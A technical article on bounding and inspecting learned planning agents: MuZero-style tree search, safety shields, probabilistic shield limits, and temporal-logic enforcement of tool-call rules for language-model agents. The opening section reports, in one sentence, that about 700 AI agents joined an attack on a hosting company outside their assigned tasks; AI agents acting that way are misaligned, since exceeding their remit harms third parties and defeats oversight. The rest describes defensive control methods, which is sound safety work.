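# Restricting what a learned planning agent can search, so that its behaviour is bounded and open to inspection

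## What a learned planner searches and what can be restricted

A planning agent is a program that compares possible courses of action before it takes one. In a learned planning agent, training supplies part of what the comparison needs: a model that predicts where an action leads, estimates of how good each outcome is, or a tendency to try some actions before others. The planner, which does the comparing, usually searches a tree of possible futures that it computes with the model. Engineers can restrict this search by removing actions, imposing rules on sequences of actions, supplying ready-made behaviours for the planner to choose among, or limiting the intermediate goals it may consider. They do so to keep the agent within limits fixed in advance, and to let a person see what it is about to do. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face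 although they recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR.

### States, actions and values

The standard description of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, define it by six items: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T$ that gives the next state, a reward $R$ for each step, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

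$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, s_0 = s\right]$$

Planners mostly work with a close relative, $Q(s,a)$, which is the same sum for an agent that takes action $a$ first.

A delivery robot is the example throughout. It works on one floor with four rooms, about 100 squares in all, and four doorways. A stairwell that the robot must not enter lies between two of the rooms. At each time step the robot moves north, east, south or west. These four moves are its primitive actions, the smallest actions available in the environment. Each move uses one unit of battery, and the robot starts with 60. Delivering the parcel gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The discount is 0.97, so a delivery on the 18th move is worth $0.97^{17}$, or about 0.60.

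The state has to include the battery level as well as the square, because the next state must depend only on the current state and action. That makes about 6,100 states, few enough for an ordinary computer to solve the problem exactly without tree search. Go and most video games can't be solved this way, which is why people build planners like the one below. There are far more sequences of moves than states. Twenty moves use a third of a full battery, and with four choices each they give $4^{20}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, sequences.

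### One simulation, step by step

Most of the relevant research examines MuZero, a planner that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the real rules of the game in its search to compute the next position, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. MuZero replaces all of that with a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, traces later work on offline learning, chance events and complicated action spaces back to MuZero.

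The network has three parts. A representation function $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. A dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a value and a set of action probabilities, known as the policy prior. The network is trained only to predict rewards, values and action probabilities accurately, and Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the hidden state has no other meaning attached to it. This makes the search hard to restrict in practice. A rule such as "never imagine the stairwell" is easy to write for a planner that searches over squares on a map, but this planner searches over blocks of numbers that nobody has matched to squares.

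MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures from the present state. It runs 50 simulations per decision in Atari games and 800 in board games. Each simulation adds at most one new node, so even 800 simulations would examine only a tiny fraction of the robot's $10^{12}$ sequences, and the learned parts determine which ones.

Each simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the search takes the action with the highest PUCT score (the name abbreviates "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees") until it reaches a branch that it has not yet explored. In the notation of Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *OptionZero*, an extension of MuZero to multi-step behaviours, the score is

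$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $P$ is the policy prior and $N$ counts earlier visits. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the prior favours and the search has neglected. MuZero lets $c$ grow slightly with the number of visits, but it starts at 1.25 and has only reached about 1.29 after 800.

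Suppose the robot stands two squares west of the stairwell and the search has run 16 simulations. The robot was trained before the stairwell was forbidden.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.50 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| East | 0.30 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| South | 0.10 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| West | 0.10 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

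The search picks east, although north has the better average. MuZero also rescales the Q values to span the range from 0 to 1, which would widen these small gaps, but this example omits that step. Suppose the highest-scoring action at the next node is a second step east, into the stairwell, and no simulation has tried that action yet.

During expansion, the dynamics function predicts the hidden state and reward for that step, the prediction function gives a value and a new prior, and the search adds a node to the tree. The stairwell is a short cut to the delivery room, so the value is high, at 0.80.

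The simulation ends with backup, which carries the new estimate to every branch on the path. Neither step earned a reward, so the estimate for the first move is $0.97^2 \times 0.80 = 0.75$. East had an average of 0.58 over three visits, and the imagined visit to the stairwell raises it to $(3 \times 0.58 + 0.75)/4 = 0.62$, which puts east above north.

After the last simulation, MuZero draws its real move with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the visit count at the root and $T$ is a temperature that falls over the course of training. If the search stopped at 17 simulations, the robot would go east 24% of the time at $T = 1$ and 2% of the time at $T = 0.25$, the lowest setting for Atari. MuZero stores this real experience, and training replays short stretches of it, five steps long in the original work. Training adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted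 rewards match the real ones, the values match the returns that followed, and the prior matches the visit counts of the search.

### Imagined, executed, tried in training

A person can limit the futures that the planner computes, the actions that the agent executes, or the actions that it tries while it learns. A limit on one of these usually doesn't carry over to the others.

MuZero already restricts execution with a mask of this sort. It removes illegal moves at the root, where it can query the environment, but nowhere deeper in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues justify this by observing that the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training data. That seems good enough for chess, where an occasional imagined illegal move at most weakens play. As a safety rule, it fails in the robot's case because the first step east is legal, and the search favoured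 that step because of the forbidden second step. An engineer could keep the robot out of the stairwell by adding a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions at the moment of execution, but the search would still include the short cut. The robot would step east, the shield would substitute a step back, and the next search would recommend east again, until the battery ran out after 60 moves with the parcel undelivered.

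Restricting imagination while leaving execution alone fails in a different way. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, among them Atari games, box-pushing puzzles, small-board Go and simulated bodies, and scored them on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full system. Agents that searched throughout training but not at all afterwards kept a median of 90.3%. Agents with only one step of lookahead in training, and none afterwards, managed 46.7%. By the end of training, then, most of the benefit of search had moved into the policy network. The figure is a median and hides some spread: Go and one of the control tasks, Acrobot, lost a good deal without search, and He and colleagues found a substantial gap in all three of their environments. Still, an agent with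 its search switched off goes on acting, often competently, on habits that earlier searches formed. If the robot learned to cut through the stairwell, deleting the stairwell from its search tree today leaves that habit in the network. (There is one exception. A move that gets no visits at the root has no chance of selection, so pruning the root does limit the very next action, provided that the agent always acts through the search.)

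Keeping the robot out of the stairwell from the first day of training doesn't stop the planner from imagining going there; it only means the planner has no experience to base its predictions on. He et al. measured how accurately a learned model predicts the results of actions the agent rarely takes. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For sampled states, they enumerated every action sequence of a fixed short length (eight steps in Cart Pole, four in the others) and compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the sequence earned. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. To let the search explore freely, they then replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities and estimated values by random play inside the model. Under these conditions, planning failed completely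 in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

A better model would not fix this by itself. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with a breadth-first one, which expands every action in turn regardless of the prior, performance collapsed even when the search ran on the true simulator. They attribute the collapse to the value estimates, which are more often badly wrong for actions the agent seldom takes.

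The policy prior normally hides the problem by steering the search towards familiar sequences, where the model is more accurate. But it does not exclude unfamiliar ones. If the step into the stairwell has a prior of 1% and no visits, its PUCT bonus is 0.09 after 50 visits to the node before it and 0.36 after 800, which can be enough to get it tried when the alternatives look poor. Only a prior of exactly zero rules the step out, and policy networks do not normally output exact zeros. Neither study tested an outright ban. Both measured sequences that agents took rarely, so applying their results to the stairwell, which the agent never entered, is a reasonable but untested inference.

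### Bounded and inspectable

An agent is bounded if every behaviour it can produce lies in a permitted set stated in advance. For the robot, the permitted set might contain every sequence of moves that stays out of the stairwell and uses at most 60 units of battery. A thousand test runs without a violation are evidence that the robot is bounded, but not proof, because a robot that enters the stairwell on 0.3% of its runs would still pass all thousand about 5% of the time. A bound in the strict sense holds whatever values the learned parts take.

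An agent is inspectable if a person can read its plan and predict its behaviour from it. Researchers on human-robot interaction call a similar property predictability, and *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from explicability and legibility. A plan is explicable if it is close to what an observer would have expected, given the goal. It is predictable if the observer can tell, once it is under way, how it will continue. It is legible if the observer can tell which goal it serves. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, several routes are equally short, so all of them are explicable, but only one makes the remaining steps clear after the first. In another, the robot takes a detour to protect its protruding arm, which no observer would have expected but which is predictable once begun. All three properties depend on the observer as much as on the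 robot. They also do not reveal the robot's real goal, since behaviour can match an observer's expectations while also serving another purpose.

Behaviour can be bounded without being open to inspection, or open to inspection without being bounded. If the robot has a perfect shield around the stairwell and a switch that stops it after 60 moves, its behaviour is bounded even if it chooses at random among the permitted moves. But nobody can say where it will be in ten moves, because the shield and the switch still permit so many sequences ($4^{60}$, about $10^{36}$, before the walls and the stairwell rule some out). A different robot might display "east through the stairwell, then to the delivery room" and always do exactly that. A person can read the plan and predict the behaviour, but nothing keeps the robot out of the stairwell unless a supervisor happens to be watching and stops it.

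### The order of work

The first step is to state the bound in terms that someone could check against a log of what the robot did. For example, "the robot is never on a stairwell square" can be checked this way, but "be careful near the stairs" is too vague.

The designer must also choose the level at which to impose a restriction. A ban on one region can apply to single moves. A rule about order, such as scanning the parcel before leaving the room, requires at least a memory of earlier moves. If a person is to read the plan, its units have to be larger still. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that work at several time scales, contrasts the forces at a robot's joints, which are hard to interpret, with skills like "reach the stairs". But planning only with a fixed set of such skills, called options, may rule out the best policy,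 which primitive actions can always express. For example, a door-opening skill that works on ordinary doors may fail on a stuck one that needs a push and a jiggle.

Whoever builds the restriction then has to decide whether to apply it to the search tree, execution, training or some combination. The stairwell ban has to apply at least to execution, to enforce it, and to the search tree, to stop the robot shuttling back and forth. Any parts of the planner that are still learned need separate tests, because limiting its moves does not ensure that a learned value is accurate or that a learned behaviour does what its label suggests.

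The last step is to judge whether the result is worth having. In the worked example, the stairwell route takes about 10 moves and the route through the doorways about 18. With a full battery, banning the stairwell makes the robot use eight more units and has little other effect. With 15 units left, the ban makes the delivery impossible, and whoever writes the bound should decide beforehand what the robot does in that case.

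## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A robot that has to stay out of the stairwell may need to refuse a move several steps before it gets there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. The paper describes a shield that works out such cases in advance from a written rule and a rough model of the surroundings. The shield blocks an action only if no later actions could then guarantee that the rule is kept. At run time it needs only the current state and the possible actions, so the agent can be a neural network, a tree search or anything else.

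### From a written rule to a mask

The first step is to write the rule in a form that a computer can check. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step from now on", $X$ means "at the next step" and $F$ means "at some step, now or later". Two rules for the delivery robot would be

$$G\,\neg\,\text{stairwell}$$

$$G\,(\text{doorway} \rightarrow X\,\neg\,\text{doorway})$$

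The stairwell formula requires that the robot is never on a stairwell square. The doorway formula requires that a robot standing in a doorway has left it one step later, so that it never blocks the way. (Bumping into the door frame and staying put would break it.)

Both rules are safety properties, which means that any run that breaks one reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel", or $F\,\text{delivered}$, is not a safety property, because without a time limit a robot that hasn't delivered yet could still do so later. A shield of this kind enforces only safety properties, so it can keep the robot out of the stairwell but can't make it deliver the parcel. Engineers write similar rules over the tool calls of language-model agents.

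The second step is to model whatever matters for the rule. For the stairwell rule, the model can leave out the parcel and the battery, which reduces about 6,100 states to 100 squares, with four moves from each. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it covers everything the real surroundings might do, even if it also covers things they never do. MuZero's dynamics network is a poor substitute because He and colleagues found that such networks are least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes, which should include the forbidden ones.

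Suppose a cleaner has mopped the square just west of the stairwell. The robot slides from that square into the stairwell 10% of the time, whichever way it tries to move. Every other square is dry.

The third step is to compute the risk of each move from each square. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

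where $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The definition therefore assumes that the robot behaves as safely as possible after this one move. The software sets $V_{\min}$ to 1 in the stairwell and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly replaces each other square's value with the risk of its safest move until the numbers settle.

| Robot's square | Move | Risk | Allowed at a threshold of 0.05 |
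|---|---|---|---|
| Two west of the stairwell (dry) | East, onto the wet square | 0.10 | No |
| Two west of the stairwell (dry) | North, south or west | 0 | Yes |
| One west of the stairwell (wet) | East, into the stairwell | 1.00 | No |
| One west of the stairwell (wet) | North, south or west | 0.10 | No |

The last step turns the table into an action mask, a list that marks each action in the current state as allowed or blocked. On the dry square, the mask allows north, south and west. On the wet square, no action passes the risk test. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and their shield allows the least risky actions there, which in this case are all except east. If the model is right and the robot starts on a dry square, it never reaches the wet square, because every move onto it has a risk of 0.10 and is blocked.

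An engineer can give the agent the mask before it chooses, or let it choose freely and have the shield replace any blocked action. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort training, as Pranger and Könighofer point out, because the action the agent chose isn't the one that produced the outcome.

With a threshold of zero, this becomes the classical shield, provided that the agent starts somewhere it can avoid a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield as a game in which the surroundings always produce the worst outcome the model allows. This guarantees that no agent using the shield can break the rule, and that the shield never interferes with an agent that would have kept the rule anyway. Both guarantees apply to the model, so they hold in the building only if the model is accurate.

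Pranger and Könighofer automated the whole procedure for MiniGrid, a popular library of small grid worlds. Their software writes out the model as readable text, computes every risk once before training, and passes the mask to the learning algorithm at each step. In their first test, an agent had to reach a goal past lava, on tiles where it slipped sideways with probability 0.1. Reaching the goal earned 1 and falling into the lava cost 1. They trained agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. Both shielded versions earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent ended up with a reasonable reward too, but it went on falling into the lava throughout training. (They plot the violations as curves and give no totals in the text.)

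The other test added a patrolling adversary. The threshold was 0, and the adversary in the model always made the worst possible move. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. Without a shield, the reward stayed low and the number of catches rose steadily. The shield evidently helped with the task as well as safety, since the agent didn't have to learn avoidance by getting caught.

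### Masking the search tree or only the final choice

A planner can apply the mask at every node of its search tree, or search without it and apply it only when picking a real move. Suppose the robot is again two squares west of the stairwell, with the floor dry. The shield now allows a step east, because the robot can still step back. Going through the stairwell, the robot would deliver on the 10th move, for a value of $0.97^{9}$, or 0.76. The route through the doorways starts north and delivers on the 18th move. Stepping east and back before taking the doorways delays delivery to the 20th.

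| First move | Value with a mask on the final choice | Value with a mask throughout the tree |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| East | 0.76 | 0.56 |

If the mask applies only to the final choice, the planner again goes east to take a shortcut that the shield will block. It also wastes the simulations it spends on the stairwell.

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, build the restriction into the search as a logical formula, which they call symbolic advice. While the search is choosing a path down the tree, a logic solver limits it to paths that satisfy the formula, whenever such paths exist. The search estimates the value of new nodes by random play (MuZero uses its value network for this), using a sampler that draws only from paths that satisfy the formula. The paper proves that the search keeps its usual convergence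 guarantees if the advice meets certain conditions. A ready-made shield can serve as the advice for choosing paths.

The method was tested on Pac-Man, in which the player eats pills in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The smaller maze has about $10^{16}$ reachable states and the larger about $10^{23}$, far too many to analyse completely. With advice to avoid the ghosts, the search matched or beat human players, and plain tree search did much worse. The baseline had no advice at all, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain could have come from masking only the final choice.

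Running a solver at every node takes a lot of computation. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a calculation for the same game that needs less, with the rule limited to the next $H$ steps. The calculation ignores the food pellets and covers only the states within $H$ steps of the current one. The robot's model is so small that a table of 400 risks, computed once, would be enough.

MuZero's nodes aren't labelled with squares, but an engineer could label them by running the safety model alongside the search. The model would start from the robot's real square and follow the same imagined moves. On a slippery floor, a node might have several possible squares, and the mask would have to allow only moves that are acceptable on all of them.

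Even then, a value network trained before the ban may still overestimate the value of the square beside the stairwell. Masking the search tree doesn't correct that error, but further training under the mask should, because the robot can visit the square and learn its new value.

### Allowing a little risk

The classical shield blocks an action if it adds any chance of a violation. If every corridor were slightly slippery, the shield might block most of the useful moves. One relaxation is to allow actions that are almost as safe as the safest one. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* describes advice of this type, which computes the best achievable probability of staying safe after each action and keeps the actions whose probability is close to the maximum.

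The trouble is that small concessions accumulate. Let $p(s)$ be the best achievable probability of staying safe from state $s$, and suppose that the shield allows an action only if it preserves at least 99% of $p(s)$ on average. After one step the agent is sure of $0.99\,p(s_0)$, after two steps $0.99^2\,p(s_0)$, and after $n$ steps

$$0.99^{n}\,p(s_0)$$

That leaves about 82% of the original safety after 20 steps, 55% after the robot's 60 moves and 37% after 100. These figures are for the worst case, an agent that always takes the riskiest allowed action. A guarantee has to cover that case, and a planner that gets more reward from risky moves may come close to it. To guarantee 99% over all 60 moves, the shield would have to preserve about 99.98% at each one. It would then block a single 1% risk even if the robot took no other risk in those 60 moves.

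The same arithmetic applies to a fixed threshold of 0.01, as in the lava world. An agent that took a 1% risk on each of 60 moves would have a 45% chance of failing. Pranger and Könighofer describe their shield as provably enforcing its threshold, but this holds only for one decision followed by the safest possible behaviour, so it doesn't limit the risk over the whole run.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on the total probability of reaching a bad state at any point in a run. It compares new shields with three existing types. The classical shield allows only actions that leave the lowest achievable risk unchanged. The multiplicative shield allows that risk to grow by at most a set factor, and the additive shield by at most a set amount. All three decide from the current state alone.

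To see why that is a problem, suppose that the safest route carries an unavoidable 10% chance of failure and passes two optional short cuts, each with a further 10% chance. Taking one short cut brings the total to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, the robot may take either short cut but not both. Whether it may take the second therefore depends on whether it took the first, which it can't tell from its current square.

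Memory solves that problem, but Heck and colleagues prove that no amount of memory lets a shield both enforce a limit on the probability of failure and allow every policy that meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into the left or the right corridor, each with a safe route and a short cut that always ends in the stairwell, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the short cut in only one corridor fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. If the robot proposes the short cut in the left corridor and the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the acceptable left-only policy. If the shield allows it, it must block the short cut on the right to stay within the limit, which interferes with the right-only policy. The shield observes only the path the robot takes, so it cannot check what the agent would have done in the other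 corridor.

For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a five-state problem in which no shield can both keep all policies within the limit and leave all acceptable policies unrestricted. The classical shield always does both when the limit is exactly zero, the only limit at which this is always possible.

A designer therefore has to choose which guarantee to weaken. The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk taken at each step of the observed path, weighted by the probability of reaching that step, and assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but the true total risk can exceed the limit. The pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It always keeps the total within the limit, but it permits no risk until there is evidence that the agent is cautious.

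The two short cuts show the difference. Suppose the robot decides by a fair coin toss whether to take the earlier one, and the limit is again 20%. The toss adds 0.045 to the lowest achievable risk of 0.10. That is within the optimistic shield's allowance of another 0.10, so it permits the toss. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst possible total, 0.271, and needs a reduction of 0.071 to get down to the limit. The toss provides a reduction of only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it. (Such running totals resemble a cost budget over a whole route.)

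Between these extremes, Heck and colleagues define the saturated shield, which keeps every policy within the limit and couldn't allow any more policies without breaking that guarantee. In the corridor example, it might allow the short cut on the left and block the one on the right. To approximate such a shield, they start with the classical one and go through a log of the agent's past choices, permitting each choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow is still within the limit. The order matters, because a useless risky choice early in the log can use up the allowance for a useful one later. The shield can also add choices while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could allow the short cut on the left at first and the one on the right later, and so fail to block an agent that takes both.

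The experiments covered a slippery corridor with a pit, two delivery-drone grids and a power-management problem, with three limits for each. One agent pursued reward greedily, one had been trained to prefer safe choices and one acted at random. These are the results for the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid, with a limit of 20%:

| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
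|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Multiplicative | 0% | 20.7% |
| Additive | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |
| Built while running, with memory | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, with memory | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The multiplicative shield matched the classical one in every test because a completely safe policy always existed, and any multiple of zero risk is zero. The additive shield often had no effect. In the power-management problem, with a limit of 1%, it allowed every action and the greedy agent failed 47.9% of the time.

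The additive shield did better in a few cases. With the random agent on the same drone grid and the same 20% limit, it allowed 83.9% of choices and the agent failed 5.2% of the time, while the shields with memory allowed about 72% of choices. The additive shield can therefore be both acceptable and more permissive, but it has to be tested with the particular agent before anyone can rely on it. The shields with memory come with a proof, but they need a complete model and up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory in these small problems. The share of choices allowed is also only a rough guide to usefulness, because a shield could allow most choices and still block a doorway the agent has to pass through.

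### Searching for a safe way round

Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state explicitly, so it only works for small problems and can't handle a robot whose position and speed are continuous. Model predictive shielding replaces the table of risks with a simulation and a backup policy, a simple controller designed only for safety, such as one that brakes. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulation ends in a safe resting state, the next state is recoverable and the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. A robot that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, as long as the model is exact.

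The weakness is that braking doesn't deliver parcels. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a small planner that looks for a safe way forward when the shield rejects an action. It searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{i} R(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^{n} Q(s_n,a_n)$$

with the condition that every state on the way is recoverable. The sum counts the reward over the next $n$ steps, and the learned value $Q$ estimates what comes after them. The agent carries out the first action and checks again at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy takes over as before, so a bad value estimate can waste time without making the agent unsafe. During training, each rejected proposal also earns a large penalty, and the agent learns from the actions that the planner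 substituted.

The paper compares the two methods on 13 simulated tasks, with a planning horizon of five steps. Averaged over the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the new method triggered the shield 76% less often. In the hardest of these, an agent had to pass through gaps in two thick rotating walls. For one of the two types of vehicle tested, the older method triggered the shield about 240 times per episode and earned a return of −0.9, while the new method triggered it 24 times and earned 13.0. Under the older method, most of these agents never got past the outer wall. In many runs the shield intervened more often as training went on, because the agent learned to head straight for the goal and the backup policy kept pushing it back, as happened with the delivery robot shuttling beside the stairwell.

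When triggered, the planner took about 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, and it didn't work with a horizon of one step. Its benefit was also uneven. With a different vehicle and a moving obstacle, the shield still intervened 105 times per episode, down from 145.

### How shields fail and what shows it

A wrong model appears in the log as violations, or near misses, after moves that the shield rated as safe. Suppose the modelled chance of sliding off the wet square is 10% and the log records 30 slides in 100 moves. That is far too many to be bad luck, and a shield with a threshold of 0.15 would have allowed a risk of 0.30. Counting slides is better than waiting for falls, because slides also happen where they do no harm. The usual remedy is to make the model more pessimistic, for instance by replacing uncertain probabilities with an opponent who picks the worst outcome, as in Pranger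 and Könighofer's patrol test. Other methods revise the model from data while the agent runs. Heck and colleagues note that their proofs would apply to such a model only if its accuracy were formally guaranteed.

A missing state variable is harder to spot, because the averages can look right. If the model doesn't record whether the floor is wet, its slide rate may be correct over the week but badly wrong on the mornings when the cleaner comes. Errors that cluster around a condition the model leaves out are a sign of this problem. An engineer can add the variable or assume that the floor is always wet.

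Sometimes the variable is real but the agent can't observe it. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies agents that share a small grid, can't communicate and see only the squares near them. Each shield tracks every situation consistent with what the agent has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In one demonstration, two agents started from known positions but could see nothing. The shield restricted them to a fixed sequence of safe positions, and an automatic check calculated that the probability of a collision was zero.

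The third failure is an empty mask, which software can log directly. In Yang and Yoshida's main tests, two agents moved at random among their allowed actions on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. The more permissive of two shields ran out of safe actions in 32.5% of runs when the agents saw only their own square, and in none when they saw one square around them. With three agents, the shield ran out in 41.4% of runs when they saw one square around them and in 2.2% when they saw two.

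Better observation doesn't help when no safe strategy exists. In Pac-Man, ghosts can close in from both sides, so Busatto-Gaston and colleagues enforce their advice only when they can. The designer then needs a fallback, such as the least risky action or a backup policy, and has to check it against all the rules. For example, halting is a common fallback, but it breaks the doorway rule if the robot is in a doorway.

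An excessively strict shield prevents accidents but lets agents complete few of their tasks. Yang and Yoshida's stricter shield often forced the agents to stay where they were. With a view of two squares, two agents never collided under it, but both reached their targets in only 5.1% of runs. Without a shield, both reached their targets in 27.3% of runs and collided in nearly all the others. The more permissive shield treated each combination of observations as a separate case, so it blocked fewer harmless moves. It also prevented every collision, and the agents reached their targets in 92.9% of runs. Collision counts alone would not distinguish the two shields, so evaluations also need to count completed tasks.

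## Rules over sequences of actions for language-model agents

A shield can usually check the delivery robot's next move from the square it is on. Checking is harder for a language-model agent, in which a large language model carries out requests by calling tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email or move money. A call to refund €60 looks the same whether or not the agent has checked who is asking for it, so whether to allow the call depends on the earlier calls and the data they returned.

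Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, which would let the agent pay any amount to anyone. Nobody can fix the recipient and amount in advance, because the agent finds them only by reading the transaction history. Yet most defences that ship with tool-using agents test one call or one prompt at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

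### One refund policy, three traces

Suppose a shop's agent has three tools. `find_user` takes an email address and returns a customer number, `get_order` returns an order's owner and total, and `refund` pays money back. The shop has three rules for refunds:

- The agent must already have identified the customer, who must own the order.
- Each order gets at most one refund.
- The refund may not exceed the order total.

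A trace is the list of calls made so far, with their results. In these traces, order 71 belongs to customer 5 and cost €80.

| Trace | Calls so far | Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `find_user` → customer 5; `get_order(71)` → customer 5, €80 | `refund(71, €95)` | Block: more than the total |
| A | The same (the blocked call never ran) | `refund(71, €60)` | Allow |
| B | `get_order(71)` → customer 5, €80 | `refund(71, €60)` | Block: no identity check |
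| C | As in A, then `refund(71, €50)` | `refund(71, €30)` | Block: second refund |

Let $\tau$ be the trace so far, $a$ the proposed call and $\Psi$ the policy. The enforcer allows the call if there is some continuation $\rho$ for which the whole sequence satisfies the policy:

$$\exists \rho:\ \tau \cdot a \cdot \rho \models \Psi$$

An extended trace that passes this test is a valid prefix. In trace A, the agent could stop after the €60 refund, so the empty continuation is enough. In trace B, nothing the agent does later can put an identity check before the refund, but it can still call `find_user` and then propose the refund again. Trace C already contains two refunds, and no later call can remove one.

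The test covers possible continuations because some rules require a later action. Suppose the shop also requires a receipt after every refund. An enforcer that demanded full compliance at every step would block all refunds, because the agent can't have sent the receipt yet. The enforcer therefore also has to check at the end of the session that the receipt was sent. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that builds its rules from a written manual, makes finishing a separate call and blocks it while the task is incomplete.

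This test is less strict than a classical shield, which guards against the worst behaviour its model of the environment allows. The test accepts a continuation even if it depends on favourable results from future calls. If the agent can send a receipt only after a successful address lookup, the enforcer will allow the refund before the lookup because the lookup might succeed. If the lookup service is down, the agent has already paid the refund and can't finish within the rules. The shop can avoid this by requiring the lookup before the refund.

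Developers can also apply the same rules to recorded sessions. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one language both to evaluate recorded sessions and to block calls as they happen, so a developer can count how many past sessions a new rule would have interrupted.

### Rules written once for a whole service

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which applies the valid-prefix test to a policy that a developer writes once for a whole service. Its language has five main predicates. `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, `Exists` requires at least one call, `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. A rule can use the result of an earlier call through `output`, and the service's current records through `state`. In slightly simplified notation, the refund policy needs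 two rules:

```
Before(refund(order=o, amount=a), True,
       f: find_user(email=.*),
       output(f) == state(owner(o)) && a <= state(total(o)))

not Seq(refund(order=o1), True, refund(order=o2), o1 == o2)
```

The first covers the customer's identity and the amount, and the second forbids two refunds on one order.

When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C reads the relevant records, adds the call to the trace, and translates the trace and the policy into logical formulas. It then passes the formulas to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, and runs the call if they can.

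If the solver Z3 finds that the formulas can't be satisfied, Agent-C discards the tool call and tries again. With an open-weight model, the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word) is available, so Agent-C can back up to the start of the call and generate a different one. Commercial providers don't expose all of these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it runs no tool and records an error for the model to read. The published algorithm lets a call through only if Z3 finds the formulas satisfiable, so a Z3 timeout should also block the call.

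Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the policy so far, any call that Agent-C returns keeps it compliant. Every session that ends normally has therefore complied throughout. This second result doesn't cover sessions that end with an obligation outstanding, which get an error marker. The proof holds however the language model behaves, because the model only makes proposals, but it assumes that the functions that read the records are correct and that no other process changes those records. It also doesn't show that the formulas express what the shop wanted.

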